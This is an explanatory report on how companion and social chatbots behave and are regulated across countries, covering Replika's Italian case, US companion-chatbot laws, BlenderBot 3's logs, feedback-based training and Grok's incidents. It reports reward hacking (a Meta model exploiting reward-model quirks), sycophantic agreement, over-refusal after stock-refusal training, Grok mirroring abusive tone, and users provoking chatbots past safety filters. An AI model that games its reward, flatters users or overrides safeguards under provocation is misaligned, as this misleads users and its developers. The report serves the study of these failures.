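On 31 March 2023 Luka asked the Garante to lift the order and listed the changes it had made. One was to restrict sexual conversations with Replika to people who had been active users on 1 February. Italy was still blocked at the time, so the new users denied this feature must have been in other countries.

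Luka presented the restriction as one of its responses to the Italian order, so the order probably influenced the app elsewhere. This is not proof, because Luka wanted the regulator to let it back into Italy and had a reason to present every recent change as compliance. The cut-off date was also the day before the order. The order may have caused the change, or hastened one that Luka was already planning because of bad press or the app stores' rules.

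In June 2023 Luka promised to end sexual conversations for everyone in Italy and to offer them a free version and a paid one with romantic but no sexual content. Payment by card would serve as an additional age check. If Luka kept this promise, three groups of adults had different access to the same app: established users abroad could have sexual conversations, new users abroad could not, and users in Italy could have at most romantic ones. These differences would have come from Luka's settings, not from the users' behaviour. The technical checks that the Garante later described covered age verification and the reporting of bad replies, but did not compare the content of Replika's conversations between countries.

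Changes of this kind can hurt users too. Chu and colleagues cite two studies, by Laestadius and colleagues and by Hanson and Bolthouse, in which updates or new moderation of companion chatbots triggered intense grief and anger, similar to the reaction to losing a relationship. Restrictions on erotic content also led to a backlash in user forums. They also cite a survey of Replika users by Maples and colleagues, in which 3% credited the chatbot with relieving suicidal thoughts. These studies rely on self-reports, but they suggest that a restriction meant to protect children in one country could distress adults in another who had become attached to the earlier version.

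### The fine of 2025

On 22 June 2023 the Garante suspended its order on six conditions. Luka had to show an updated privacy policy to Italian users, ask for a date of birth at registration, stop rejected minors from immediately entering a different date, and give users an easy way to exercise their data rights. It also had to submit plans for keeping out minors and for letting users report inappropriate replies. In July Luka wrote that it had done all this.

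The regulator completed its investigation on 10 April 2025. It found that at the time of the original order Luka had not identified a legal basis for its uses of personal data, had not informed users adequately and had taken no effective steps to keep out children. The published decision omits the amount of the fine, but the Garante's press release of 19 May 2025, *AI*, gives it as 5 million euros. According to Lincoln Daily News' *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*, Luka was earning about $2 million a month in early 2023 from extra features such as voice chats, so the fine equalled less than three months of that revenue.

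More than two years after the order, the new age check was still easy to get around. Someone it had turned away could register with another email address in a private browser window. A child who had lied about their date of birth could later enter the real one in the profile and keep using the app. The system also asked users to confirm their age only if they stated unambiguously that they were under 18. Users could now flag a reply as inappropriate, but the regulator could not establish what happened afterwards.

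Luka appealed against the Garante's decision. In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the Garante's €15 million fine on OpenAI, almost entirely on one procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*. Procedure could matter in Luka's case too, because Luka had argued that its establishment in the Netherlands made the Dutch authority responsible. The Garante had dismissed this for lack of evidence.

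### Laws on companion chatbots

When the Garante issued its order, it had to rely on general data protection law. Legislators, mostly in the United States, have since written rules specifically for companion chatbots.

| Jurisdiction | Rules | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | First companion law | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| California | SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
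| Hawaii | Companion law | In force |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island, Washington | Companion laws | Passed, taking effect in 2027 |
| California | SB 1119, on child safety | Signed in September 2026 |
| New York | S. 9051-B, on features unsafe for minors | Signed on 28 October 2026, taking effect on 1 January 2027 |
| China | First rules on AI companions | Issued by August 2026 |
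| European Union | KIDS Act | Proposed on 17 September 2026 |

China's rules limit the use of companion systems, and *What to Know About China's First AI Companion Rules* (Feng, 2026) argues that they reveal a gap in American regulation. American laws differ in what they cover. Most apply to chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over several conversations, but those in five states cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. States can also act under older laws. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 for violating consumer protection law.

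### Disclosure and breaks

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the first twelve state laws all require providers to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI system. Some states require this only at the start, and others also require reminders during long conversations. Washington goes furthest by requiring providers to stop a chatbot from telling any user that it is human. Several other states prohibit this only when the user is a minor.

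Requiring an on-screen notice can have quite different effects from banning false claims. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips quotes companion chatbots' replies when someone asked them in November 2026 whether they were human. A time traveller character on Character.AI said yes, and the site's Oscar Wilde character claimed to feel pain, joy and a desire for better champagne. An app could satisfy a law that requires only disclosure by displaying a notice above such a conversation, while Washington's law would require the provider to change the reply itself. The examples are few, and people who choose to talk to an Oscar Wilde character presumably know it isn't really him.

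TechInformed reports that California's SB 243 requires chatbots to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to an AI and to suggest a break. New York's first law requires regular notices for all users during extended use. The average Zeta user spent less than three hours a day on the app in 2025, so a teenager in California with the same habits might never see a reminder. The laws California enacted in September 2026 also limit chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

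### Crisis response

All twelve laws require a procedure for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves, and referring them to crisis services. Tobey and colleagues note that states usually make this a condition of offering the chatbot. Several laws extend the procedure to other dangers, such as eating disorders or violence towards other people. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require providers to do more for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon's law calls for clinical expertise to guide this additional help, and Hawaii's requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts.

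Luka's 2023 filters would have met these rules only in part. Luka said the filters responded by offering self-help resources, which comes close to a referral, or by changing the subject, which does not. The incoherent answers and non-answers in Chu and colleagues' screenshots would also have failed. These exchanges predate all of the laws and cannot show how often today's companion apps comply.

### Minors and age checks

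Ten of the twelve laws give providers additional duties toward users under 18. Providers generally have to take reasonable measures to block sexually explicit content, avoid manipulative ways of prolonging conversations, and give parents some control over privacy settings and screen time. Connecticut is stricter and forbids offering minors a companion chatbot at all if its provider could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions.

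Most of these duties apply only when a provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor, which gives providers little incentive to find out. Colorado and Georgia therefore require commercially reasonable methods of estimating age, although in Georgia the duty depends on the risk that users will reach sexually explicit features.

New York's second law, the State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), reverses the default by prohibiting providers from offering twelve listed kinds of unsafe feature to anyone in the state until an approved method has established that the user is not a minor. Providers may accept a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. They must offer more than one method of checking, and at least one must work without government identification or let the user remain anonymous to the provider. A violation can cost up to $25,000, and a court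 can order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of any algorithm trained on it. The date-of-birth check that the Garante tested in 2025 would not be enough, because it relied on users to give their true age.

California chose to regulate the developer's process more than individual replies. SB 1119 requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour. Companies must also publish annual assessments of risks to children and submit to independent audits, as Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, points out that a company can show California its procedures, while New York's law may make it liable for what its chatbot told one child on one occasion. New York's law covers features that produce a prohibited reply "at any point" during an interaction, but does not specify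 whether a single unexpected reply would count.

Apple's new 18+ rating for such companions will apply by 12 January 2027, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026). In 2023 Luka told the Garante that it had rated Replika 17+, then the highest rating Apple allowed.

### Emotional dependence and memory

The newest rules cover the features that make a chatbot feel like a companion. New York's second law prohibits a chatbot from telling minors that it has human emotions or a personal relationship with them, from flattering them, and from asking about their feelings unless they raise the subject. The European Union's proposed KIDS Act is less specific. Article 14 would require providers to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends.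 But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Providers would have to assess the risks before releasing a chatbot that minors can use, and most would also have to monitor those risks afterwards. The proposal covers general chatbots as well as companions.

Both texts restrict memory. In New York, a chatbot may not use a minor's personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago. Brinsa repeats a Future of Privacy Forum example in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar with peanuts. The chatbot may be unable to use the earlier conversation to warn the child. By default, the KIDS Act would also stop systems from reusing a minor's earlier conversations, but it makes an exception for safety. A European chatbot could therefore take into account that a teenager had spoken of suicide the night before. New York's ban has no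 such exception, although the state's older duty to detect and respond to a crisis still applies.

Dependence is also harder to test for than a sexual or violent reply. Roeingh describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely, says it missed the child and promises always to be there. Each message looks harmless on its own, and the problem appears only over weeks. A test of single replies would miss it, and so would a moderation tool like the one Chu and colleagues used.

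Roeingh adds that Article 14 does not expressly cover how developers train their models, even though training can produce the agreeable, empathetic manner that encourages attachment. For example, if Replika users often press "love" when a companion says it missed them, fine-tuning on those reactions could make such messages more common in every country where Luka uses the model, even if no one at the company designed a feature to create dependence.

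## BlenderBot 3 and the measured effect of hostile users

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website on 5 August 2022 and let adults in the United States talk to it. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) released more than 353,000 of the conversations without identifying details and measured how often the users and the chatbot wrote something inappropriate. BlenderBot 3's language model is far weaker than today's, so its exact failure rates are out of date, but the logs remain useful because companies have rarely published anything similar since. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a later Meta paper on social chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) still call the development of conversational models "largely opaque".

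### Safety layers and feedback buttons

Shuster and colleagues added several safety checks to BlenderBot 3. A separate model, called a safety classifier, classified each user message as safe or unsafe in the context of the conversation, and a keyword list flagged particular words. If either check flagged a message, BlenderBot 3 changed the subject. The system then ran the same two checks on the chatbot's draft reply and replaced an unsafe draft before the user saw it. Messages about self-harm or medical topics such as covid triggered prepared answers.

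Users could press thumbs up or thumbs down on any reply. After a thumbs down, they chose a reason: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or something else. The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it should have said instead. Users could also untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data, so the published logs leave out those conversations.

Before the release, Shuster and colleagues tested the model without these outer checks. They counted a reply as unsafe if at least one of three automatic tools flagged it. The tools flagged 1.1% of replies to safe messages, 21.7% of replies to unsafe messages and 27.8% of replies to unsafe messages written to provoke a chatbot. Meta therefore knew that the mix of users would affect how often the model replied unsafely. Its release paper also reproduced conversations in which unsafe replies had got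 past the filters.

### Harm rates in standard and adversarial conversations

Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations from the launch to 17 November 2022. They classed a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and as standard otherwise. They describe about 30% of participants as adversarial, but they sorted conversations rather than people. Adversarial conversations made up 26% of the total and contained 28.9% of the chatbot's messages.

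Paid annotators then judged about 13,000 individual messages, with three people voting on each.

| Messages judged inappropriate | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by users | 4.8% | 23.0% | 10.3% |
| Written by BlenderBot 3 | 0.59% | 2.4% | 1.1% |

BlenderBot 3 was about four times as likely to write something inappropriate in an adversarial conversation as in a standard one. The people provoking it wrote inappropriate messages almost ten times as often as it did. If 1.1% of its replies were inappropriate, the chatbot would have sent roughly 30,000 of them in three and a half months. There would have been about one for every three adversarial conversations and one for every 14 or 15 standard ones, so a journalist could easily have found an example.

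The chatbot's other mistakes were also more common in adversarial conversations. Annotators rated 85.5% of its messages good in standard conversations and 77.2% in adversarial ones, where more replies were off topic or ignored the user. The safety layer may have caused some of these replies, because it changes the subject after an offensive message.

The inappropriate rates are imprecise because they rest on few cases. Only about 6,000 of the annotated messages came from the chatbot, and 1.1% of those, fewer than 70, were inappropriate. If the sample divided between the two groups as the full data did, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.4% to 0.8% for the standard group and 1.7% to 3.1% for the adversarial group. The adversarial rate is clearly higher, but the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

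### Changing the user mix

These figures make it possible to estimate how much the user mix affected the total. Let a be the share of the chatbot's messages that belong to adversarial conversations. The overall rate of inappropriate messages is then

R = (1 − a) × 0.59% + a × 2.4%

| Share of messages in adversarial conversations | Overall rate R |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.59% |
| 5% | 0.68% |
| 28.9% (observed) | 1.1% |
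| 60% | 1.68% |
| 100% | 2.4% |

BlenderBot 3 gave inappropriate replies at four times the ordinary rate in hostile conversations. At that ratio, a population with a hostile share of 60% instead of 5% would receive about two and a half times as many inappropriate replies. The difference between the invented markets A and B was much larger because their harm rate in hostile conversations was 100 times the ordinary rate. Adversarial conversations produced about 62% of BlenderBot 3's inappropriate messages, but keeping every hostile user away would have cut the overall rate by only about half.

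The calculation assumes that the two rates stay fixed while the shares change, so the overall rate can never exceed 2.4%, however many users are hostile. But a larger hostile group could also be more skilful, especially if its members shared tricks as Tay's attackers did. The bare model's 27.8% in the pre-release test, though measured by stricter automatic tools, suggests that the rate could rise if users found ways around the filters. The 2.4% ceiling applies only to the methods these users tried against these filters.

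### Whether the split is circular

The chatbot's own offensive messages probably had little effect on which conversations the safety classifier placed in the adversarial group. Xu and colleagues counted flagged messages "across the conversation", which apparently includes the chatbot's, so the way the group was selected could partly explain why it contained more offensive replies. But the same classifier had already checked every reply before the user saw it. The inappropriate replies in the logs are therefore mostly ones it had missed, which would seldom have counted towards the 5%. The effect could be larger if the flags also included drafts that the filter had replaced.

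The classifier assessed messages in context. If BlenderBot 3 insulted a user who then swore back, the user's reply could have moved the conversation into the adversarial group. The fourfold difference is therefore an association between hostile conversations and bad replies, and the chatbot may have provoked some of the hostility. Xu and colleagues think users who goaded the chatbot or were toxic themselves prompted most of its unsafe replies, but they did not publish a count of how many hostile exchanges each side started.

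The 5% line is also arbitrary, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, and they repeated the analysis with lower ones.

| Flagged messages needed | Conversations classed as adversarial | Chatbot messages in them | Inappropriate replies, standard | Inappropriate replies, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5% | 26% | 29% | 0.59% | 2.4% |
| More than 2% | 42% | 53% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| More than 1% | 47% | 63% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

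The average conversation had about 23 messages. At the 1% threshold, a single flagged message made any conversation of fewer than 100 messages count as adversarial, and at the 5% threshold it did the same for any conversation of fewer than 20. One false alarm could therefore put a short, polite chat in the adversarial group. The chatbot did worse in adversarial conversations at every threshold, so the main finding holds. But "60% adversarial" would describe an unusually hostile population at the 5% threshold and roughly BlenderBot 3's actual users at 1%. Anyone who applies these harm rates to other users has to measure those users' hostility in the same way.

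### Publicity and design

The mix of BlenderBot 3's users seems to have changed within one country. Before the public launch, Meta attracted some users with a small advertising campaign. Xu and colleagues write that these people were adversarial much less often than later users, triggered the safety classifier less and talked less about divisive politics. News articles and social media posts followed the launch, and many users then wanted to discuss politics, Facebook, Meta and its chief executive. The publicity may have attracted people who wanted to test the chatbot, or given ordinary visitors the idea of testing it.

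Xu and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, and the early data described in other Meta papers fits it poorly. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that annotators rated 31% of users' messages as poor and 42% of those as rude or inappropriate. That is 13% of all messages, slightly more than the 10.3% in the later logs. Shuster and colleagues report the same percentages for the period of the advertising campaign. The early sample may have been very small, since Ju and colleagues labelled only 527 messages from 81 conversations for their own test. If so, a few persistent trolls could have raised the figure.

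The website's design may have mattered too. Players of LIGHT, an earlier Meta text game, earned points for playing a fantasy character well, and most of them behaved well. Xu and colleagues also found that giving BlenderBot 3 a friendly face could encourage friendlier conversations. *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (2023) adds that a site's design probably affects how readily people give feedback. Two countries with equally polite populations could therefore produce different logs if the developer used a different interface in each.

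### What users' complaints were worth

About 31% of users gave some feedback, but they reacted to only around one reply in twenty. Very few reactions concerned offensive content. Users marked 2,272 replies as inappropriate, but annotators who reviewed these replies called 45.8% of them good.

Trolls who deliberately pressed the wrong button can explain only a little of the disagreement between users and annotators. Annotators rated 44.0% of flagged replies as good in standard conversations and 50.0% in adversarial ones, so ordinary users disagreed with them almost as often as adversarial users did. People may have different ideas of what is rude, or a reply may offend someone for reasons that a stranger reading it later cannot see. The flags were still informative, since annotators rated 82.5% of replies without feedback and 89.7% of those with a thumbs up as good.

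Users also missed or ignored most of the replies that annotators objected to. Even if every flagged reply that annotators rated bad was inappropriate, users had flagged only about 4% of the estimated 30,000 inappropriate replies. A company that measured safety by counting complaints would have greatly underestimated the number of such replies.

### Learning from helpers and ignoring trolls

Meta wanted to train the next version on this feedback, so it had to decide whose feedback to trust. Ju and colleagues built SafetyMix, a test in which simulated users teach a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. "Helpers" label messages correctly, while ordinary "trolls" give the wrong label 80% of the time. Each simulated user contributes about ten messages, and the training set has only 200, to make the task hard.

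The classifier's error rate rose from 4% when all the users were helpers to 31% when half were trolls. Ju and colleagues tried three main ways to remove the bad labels. All three involved training a model on part of the data, using it to predict the labels of the rest, and looking for disagreements between its predictions and the users' labels.

| Method | Error rate with half trolls |
|---|---|
| No filter | 31% |
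| Remove all data from users who often disagree with the model | 23% |
| Remove single messages whose labels disagree | 19% |
| Remove the worst users, then the remaining suspicious messages | 12% |
| Remove every troll message with perfect knowledge | 8% |

Removing whole users was too crude on its own, because trolls sometimes tell the truth and the classifier lost those correct labels too. The combination worked best. A softer method scored each message x by

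score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(x)

where f(x) is the probability that the model gives to the user's label, g(x) is the average of this probability over the same user's other messages, and α sets the balance between the two. Suppose that α is 0.5 and a doubtful message has an f of 0.6. If its author's other messages average 0.9, it scores 0.75. If they average 0.2, it scores 0.4, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would remove it. The same message can thus count as evidence from one person and as trolling from another. With half trolls, this method had an error rate of 15%.

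All these filters failed against "gaslight trolls", who send only subtle unsafe messages and always label them safe. The error rate was 21% without a filter and 28% with the best combination, because the filters had no correctly labelled examples of such messages for comparison. Ju and colleagues consider this kind of troll realistic. The situation also resembles training a chatbot to imitate its users' messages without labels, since every offensive message then counts as a good one.

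The filters also have a weakness that the simulation could not reveal. They measure trust by agreement with a model trained on everyone's labels. Each message in SafetyMix has a correct label, but in real use an honest minority with a different sense of what is offensive would look much like trolls. If one model served several countries, such a filter could discard a small country's feedback because it disagreed with a large country's.

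On real BlenderBot 3 conversations, the softer method identified troll messages better than a filter that judged each message alone. The test did not measure whether a chatbot trained on the filtered data behaved better. Ju and colleagues used only English data from the United States, and they expect trolls to behave differently in other deployments, such as Tay and XiaoIce.

### How BlenderBot 3x used the feedback

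Xu and colleagues next trained reward models to estimate whether annotators would call a message good. The model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions agreed with the annotators 80.7% of the time. Filtering out unreliable users raised this to 82.0%, a far smaller gain than in the simulation. Fewer than 2,000 annotator judgements produced a slightly better model than about 79,000 user reactions did. This comparison favours the annotators, though, because Xu and colleagues used annotators' opinions as the correct answers. The test counted users as wrong whenever they disagreed with the annotators, even in good faith.

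The reward model could label every past reply, including the great majority that no user had rated. Xu and colleagues trained the chatbot to imitate the good replies and used a method called the Cringe loss to make the bad ones less likely. At each word of a bad reply, the method picks another word that the model already considers likely and compares the two. If the model gives the bad word a score of b and the alternative a score of p, the loss is

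loss = −log(eᵖ / (eᵖ + eᵇ))

Training changes the weights to reduce this number, which is 0.69 when the scores are equal and about 0.05 when the alternative scores three points higher. The model therefore learns to give a higher score to something else it might plausibly have written, which guides it more than a penalty alone would.

Experiments on a smaller version, with 3 billion parameters, compared several ways to learn from the public.

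| Training data | Replies that the reward model rated good |
|---|---|
| Original model | 83.3% |
| All users' messages, as examples to imitate | 79.0% |
| Users' thumbs up and down, used directly | 85.1% |
| Past replies labelled by the reward model | 90.4% |
| The same, with a second round on new replies | 94.5% |

Imitating the users made the chatbot worse, which is direct evidence that unfiltered learning from the public can harm a chatbot. The gains in the last rows are less certain because the reward model that selected the training examples also scored the results.

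Xu and colleagues therefore had annotators compare the full-size models. The annotators rated 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's replies good and 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's, while inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. The 213 conversations in this test contained nothing unsafe before the chatbot's reply, so the result is weak evidence of how BlenderBot 3x handled hostile users. In a separate test of 957 conversations, members of the public also preferred the new version, giving a thumbs up to 3.47% of its replies and 2.12% of the old version's.

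Training the chatbot on replies labelled by a general reward model did not make it safer with hostile users. In the most hostile of four groups of conversations, the small original model gave safe replies 64.2% of the time, compared with 59.8% after this training. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model covered many qualities besides safety and labelled some unsafe replies as good.

Teaching the model when to decline did help. Xu and colleagues added a refusal as the correct answer to unsafe conversations, and the share of safe replies in the most hostile group rose to 99.4%. But with a single stock refusal, the small model began to refuse everywhere, much as Zo had done with religion, and the reward model rated only 39.7% of its replies good. Varying the refusals and marking them as bad answers in safe conversations solved most of this. The share of replies rated good returned to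 90.4%, and 99.6% of replies in the most hostile group were safe. The safety figures are probably too high, since the classifier that measured them had also selected the unsafe training examples.

That classifier was new. Meta had trained the original mostly on conversations by paid workers. The scores here are out of 100 and combine how many unsafe messages a classifier finds with how often its alarms are right. The original scored between 80 and 94 on older test sets but only 51 on BlenderBot 3's real conversations. Training on those conversations raised the score to 98. The score of 51 is somewhat unfair to the original, because it had already filtered the conversations and the unsafe replies left in them were the ones it had missed. Even so, a good score on paid workers' conversations did not guarantee a good score with the public, although both groups wrote in English.

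### Training on user reactions since 2025

Companies now train much more capable chatbots on far more user reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from Meta AI, Meta's general assistant. About 0.1% of replies received one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then showed three versions to randomly chosen users and collected at least a million user messages for each.

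| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The new versions were more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also said goodbye more often, and the third version sometimes did so in reply after reply. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the training had rewarded farewells. Microsoft's target for XiaoIce was turns per session, which would have penalised this habit. How a company collects approval can therefore shape a chatbot as much as what users want.

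Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the main uses of a social chatbot. Han and colleagues also found that earning hearts conflicted with safety, because users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right. Both heart-trained versions scored lower on safety despite the separate safety reward.

Nie and colleagues report on 15 versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement. The exception, version 12, shows that training on user data can go wrong even without hostile users. A reward model based on user traffic scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, while one based on internal conversations did so in only 43.7%. Real users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9% with version 12. The training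 had exploited quirks of the first reward model, and the chatbot had also begun to overuse emoji. Meta now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning.

Nie and colleagues found individual user signals too noisy to serve as the main reward. They relied mostly on trained annotators, and used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation only to select training examples. Some bias remained even with annotators. The reward model favoured English replies to people who wrote in Hindi, and on a set of difficult cases the chatbot answered in the wrong language 75% of the time. After Meta added Hindi examples and corrected the reward model, this fell to 1.5%. The people writing in Hindi had received worse replies because of preferences built into training, regardless of how they behaved.

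OpenAI partly blamed user ratings when GPT-4o began to flatter people in 2025, but training on user approval does not always produce flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of people's choices between chatbot replies. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right.

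The result also depended on who was choosing between the replies. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, visitors to Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. Annotators for Community Alignment, recruited from five countries to capture diverse values, favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. The instructions and the sample conversations differed too, so nationality may not be the reason. But a developer who trained one model on each dataset could get two chatbots that respond quite differently to the same invalid claim.

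Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect without any training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A chatbot that stores such profiles can therefore become more flattering as it collects information about someone, even if its weights never change.

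## Grok on X and Comment Robert on Weibo

Unlike BlenderBot 3, Grok serves many countries at once. Anyone on X can bring it into a public thread by writing "@grok" and a question. xAI describes changes to Grok's instructions as changes to the whole service and mentions no country-specific versions. So of all these chatbots, Grok comes closest to one model serving many populations, though outsiders cannot check that every country always gets the same instructions.

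### Abuse in Hindi, March 2025

In mid-March 2025, Grok answered provocations from Indian users with Hindi slang, some of it obscene. In one widely reported exchange, it swore at a user and then wrote that it had only been having a little fun. The OECD's *Grok AI's Abusive Response on Social Media* collects press reports on the incident. Within days, India's IT ministry was in contact with X about the language, and supporters and opponents of the ruling party were arguing over Grok's political answers.

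*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes an expert who says that xAI trained Grok partly on posts from X, where Hindi abuse is easy to find. Users therefore did not have to teach Grok these words, and its replies were probably elicited behaviour. The press reports do not compare the replies with Grok's answers to similar provocation in English, so they do not show whether Grok was ruder in Hindi or its rudeness was just bigger news in India.

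The OECD's collection also shows how much an incident count depends on classification. It automatically labels one newspaper's report of the insult an AI incident because the abuse harmed people, and another newspaper's report of the same insult "complementary information" because that report described no harm.

### Two changes of instructions in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler in English and called itself "MechaHitler". The same day, it gave offensive answers in Polish about Prime Minister Donald Tusk, his main rival Jarosław Kaczyński and the late Pope John Paul II, according to PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model*. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) describes similar answers to questions in Turkish. The Turkish authorities said the answers insulted President Recep Tayyip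 Erdogan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values.

xAI had changed Grok's instructions twice in the preceding days. Over the weekend of 4 July, it added lines to the published instructions telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Fortune (2025) notes that Grok still had to substantiate such claims.

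xAI blamed the second change. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had added a set of outdated instructions. They remained active for 16 hours, until xAI switched off Grok's replies on X. The company then ran ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter, and identified three harmful lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, and another told it to reply like a human and be engaging. The third told it to "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its answer.

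The third line told Grok to match whatever was already in the thread, so identical instructions could produce different scandals in different countries. An antisemitic thread in English would draw antisemitic replies, and a foul-mouthed Polish argument about Tusk would draw abuse in Polish. xAI said the fault was independent of the language model and had not affected its other Grok services. If so, the model's weights were the same before, during and after those 16 hours.

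The timing mostly fits this explanation. The 16 hours began at 8 a.m. on 8 July in Poland and 9 a.m. in Turkey, and PAP dates the Polish replies to that day. But Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* reports that antisemitic posts by Grok had come to light at the weekend, before the second change. Either that date is imprecise, or the published instructions had already caused some of the posts.

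Outsiders cannot settle the question from xAI's records. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions after an earlier incident in May, but Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found that the published history did not include the line about offending politically correct people.

### "Too eager to please"

Elon Musk, xAI's owner, emphasised something different on 9 July, before the company published its explanation. He wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated, essentially". The newspaper Dawn reports that he also attributed the incident to a user who had sought a controversial statement "and obviously got it".

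Musk's account is compatible with xAI's, since an instruction to reflect a user's tone makes a chatbot easier to manipulate, but Musk leaves out who had made Grok so compliant. His account also doesn't explain every reply, because Engadget reports that Grok sometimes mentioned the Nazis without prompting. And if users were the only cause, people writing in English, Polish and Turkish would all have had to become much more provocative at about the same time.

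Publicity could have caused some of that coincidence. Japanese users started asking Rinna about Hitler within a day of Tay's failure, and people who saw screenshots of Grok may have tried the same in their own languages. xAI said it had switched Grok off partly because abusive use was increasing. The instructions and the users would then have multiplied each other's effect. Suppose, for illustration, that hostile conversations rise from 5% to 15% of the total and the harm rate within them rises from 2% to 20%. The new users alone would triple the harmful output from hostile conversations, the new instructions alone would multiply it by ten, and both together would multiply it by thirty. No fixed percentage of the harm can therefore be attributed to the users.

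An incident in May 2025 separates the two causes better. Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. Czopek reports that one person had only asked whether the details of a baseball pitcher's pay were accurate, which was not a provocation. xAI attributed the answers to an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

The New York Times also tested how changes to Grok's instructions affected its answers. According to The Decoder's summary, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July, especially those about government and the economy. Answers about abortion and discrimination still leaned left. Changing the instructions can therefore quickly shift a chatbot's politics in every country, though its training may limit the shift.

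### A court order and a complaint

The insults that the authorities identified are crimes in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison. On 9 July a criminal court in Ankara blocked access to some of Grok's content, after officials had identified about 50 posts. The transport minister said that Turkey would block Grok completely if necessary. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* found that the chatbot was still accessible there afterwards. The order blocked particular answers in Turkey but did not stop the model from writing similar ones.

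Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, wrote to the European Commission the same day. He asked it to investigate a possible breach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and warned that Poland could ban X. India's ministry had contacted the company in March about the Hindi abuse.

In the same week, what was probably the same system produced insults about the leaders of Turkey and Poland, and the two countries responded differently mainly because their laws differ.

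### Edited photographs and restrictions by country

In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis, lingerie or sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites an estimate of up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, studied 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok from the last week of December. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images AI Forensics examined showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of these showed people who appeared to be women. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

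Users asked for these images, but xAI had decided which requests Grok would fulfil. Grok usually refused to undress people completely but agreed to put them in revealing clothes. Laws differ on whether images of the second kind are illegal. The American Take It Down Act, for example, covers "intimate" images, which lawyers typically take to mean nude ones, so an edited bikini picture could be legal in the United States and illegal elsewhere.

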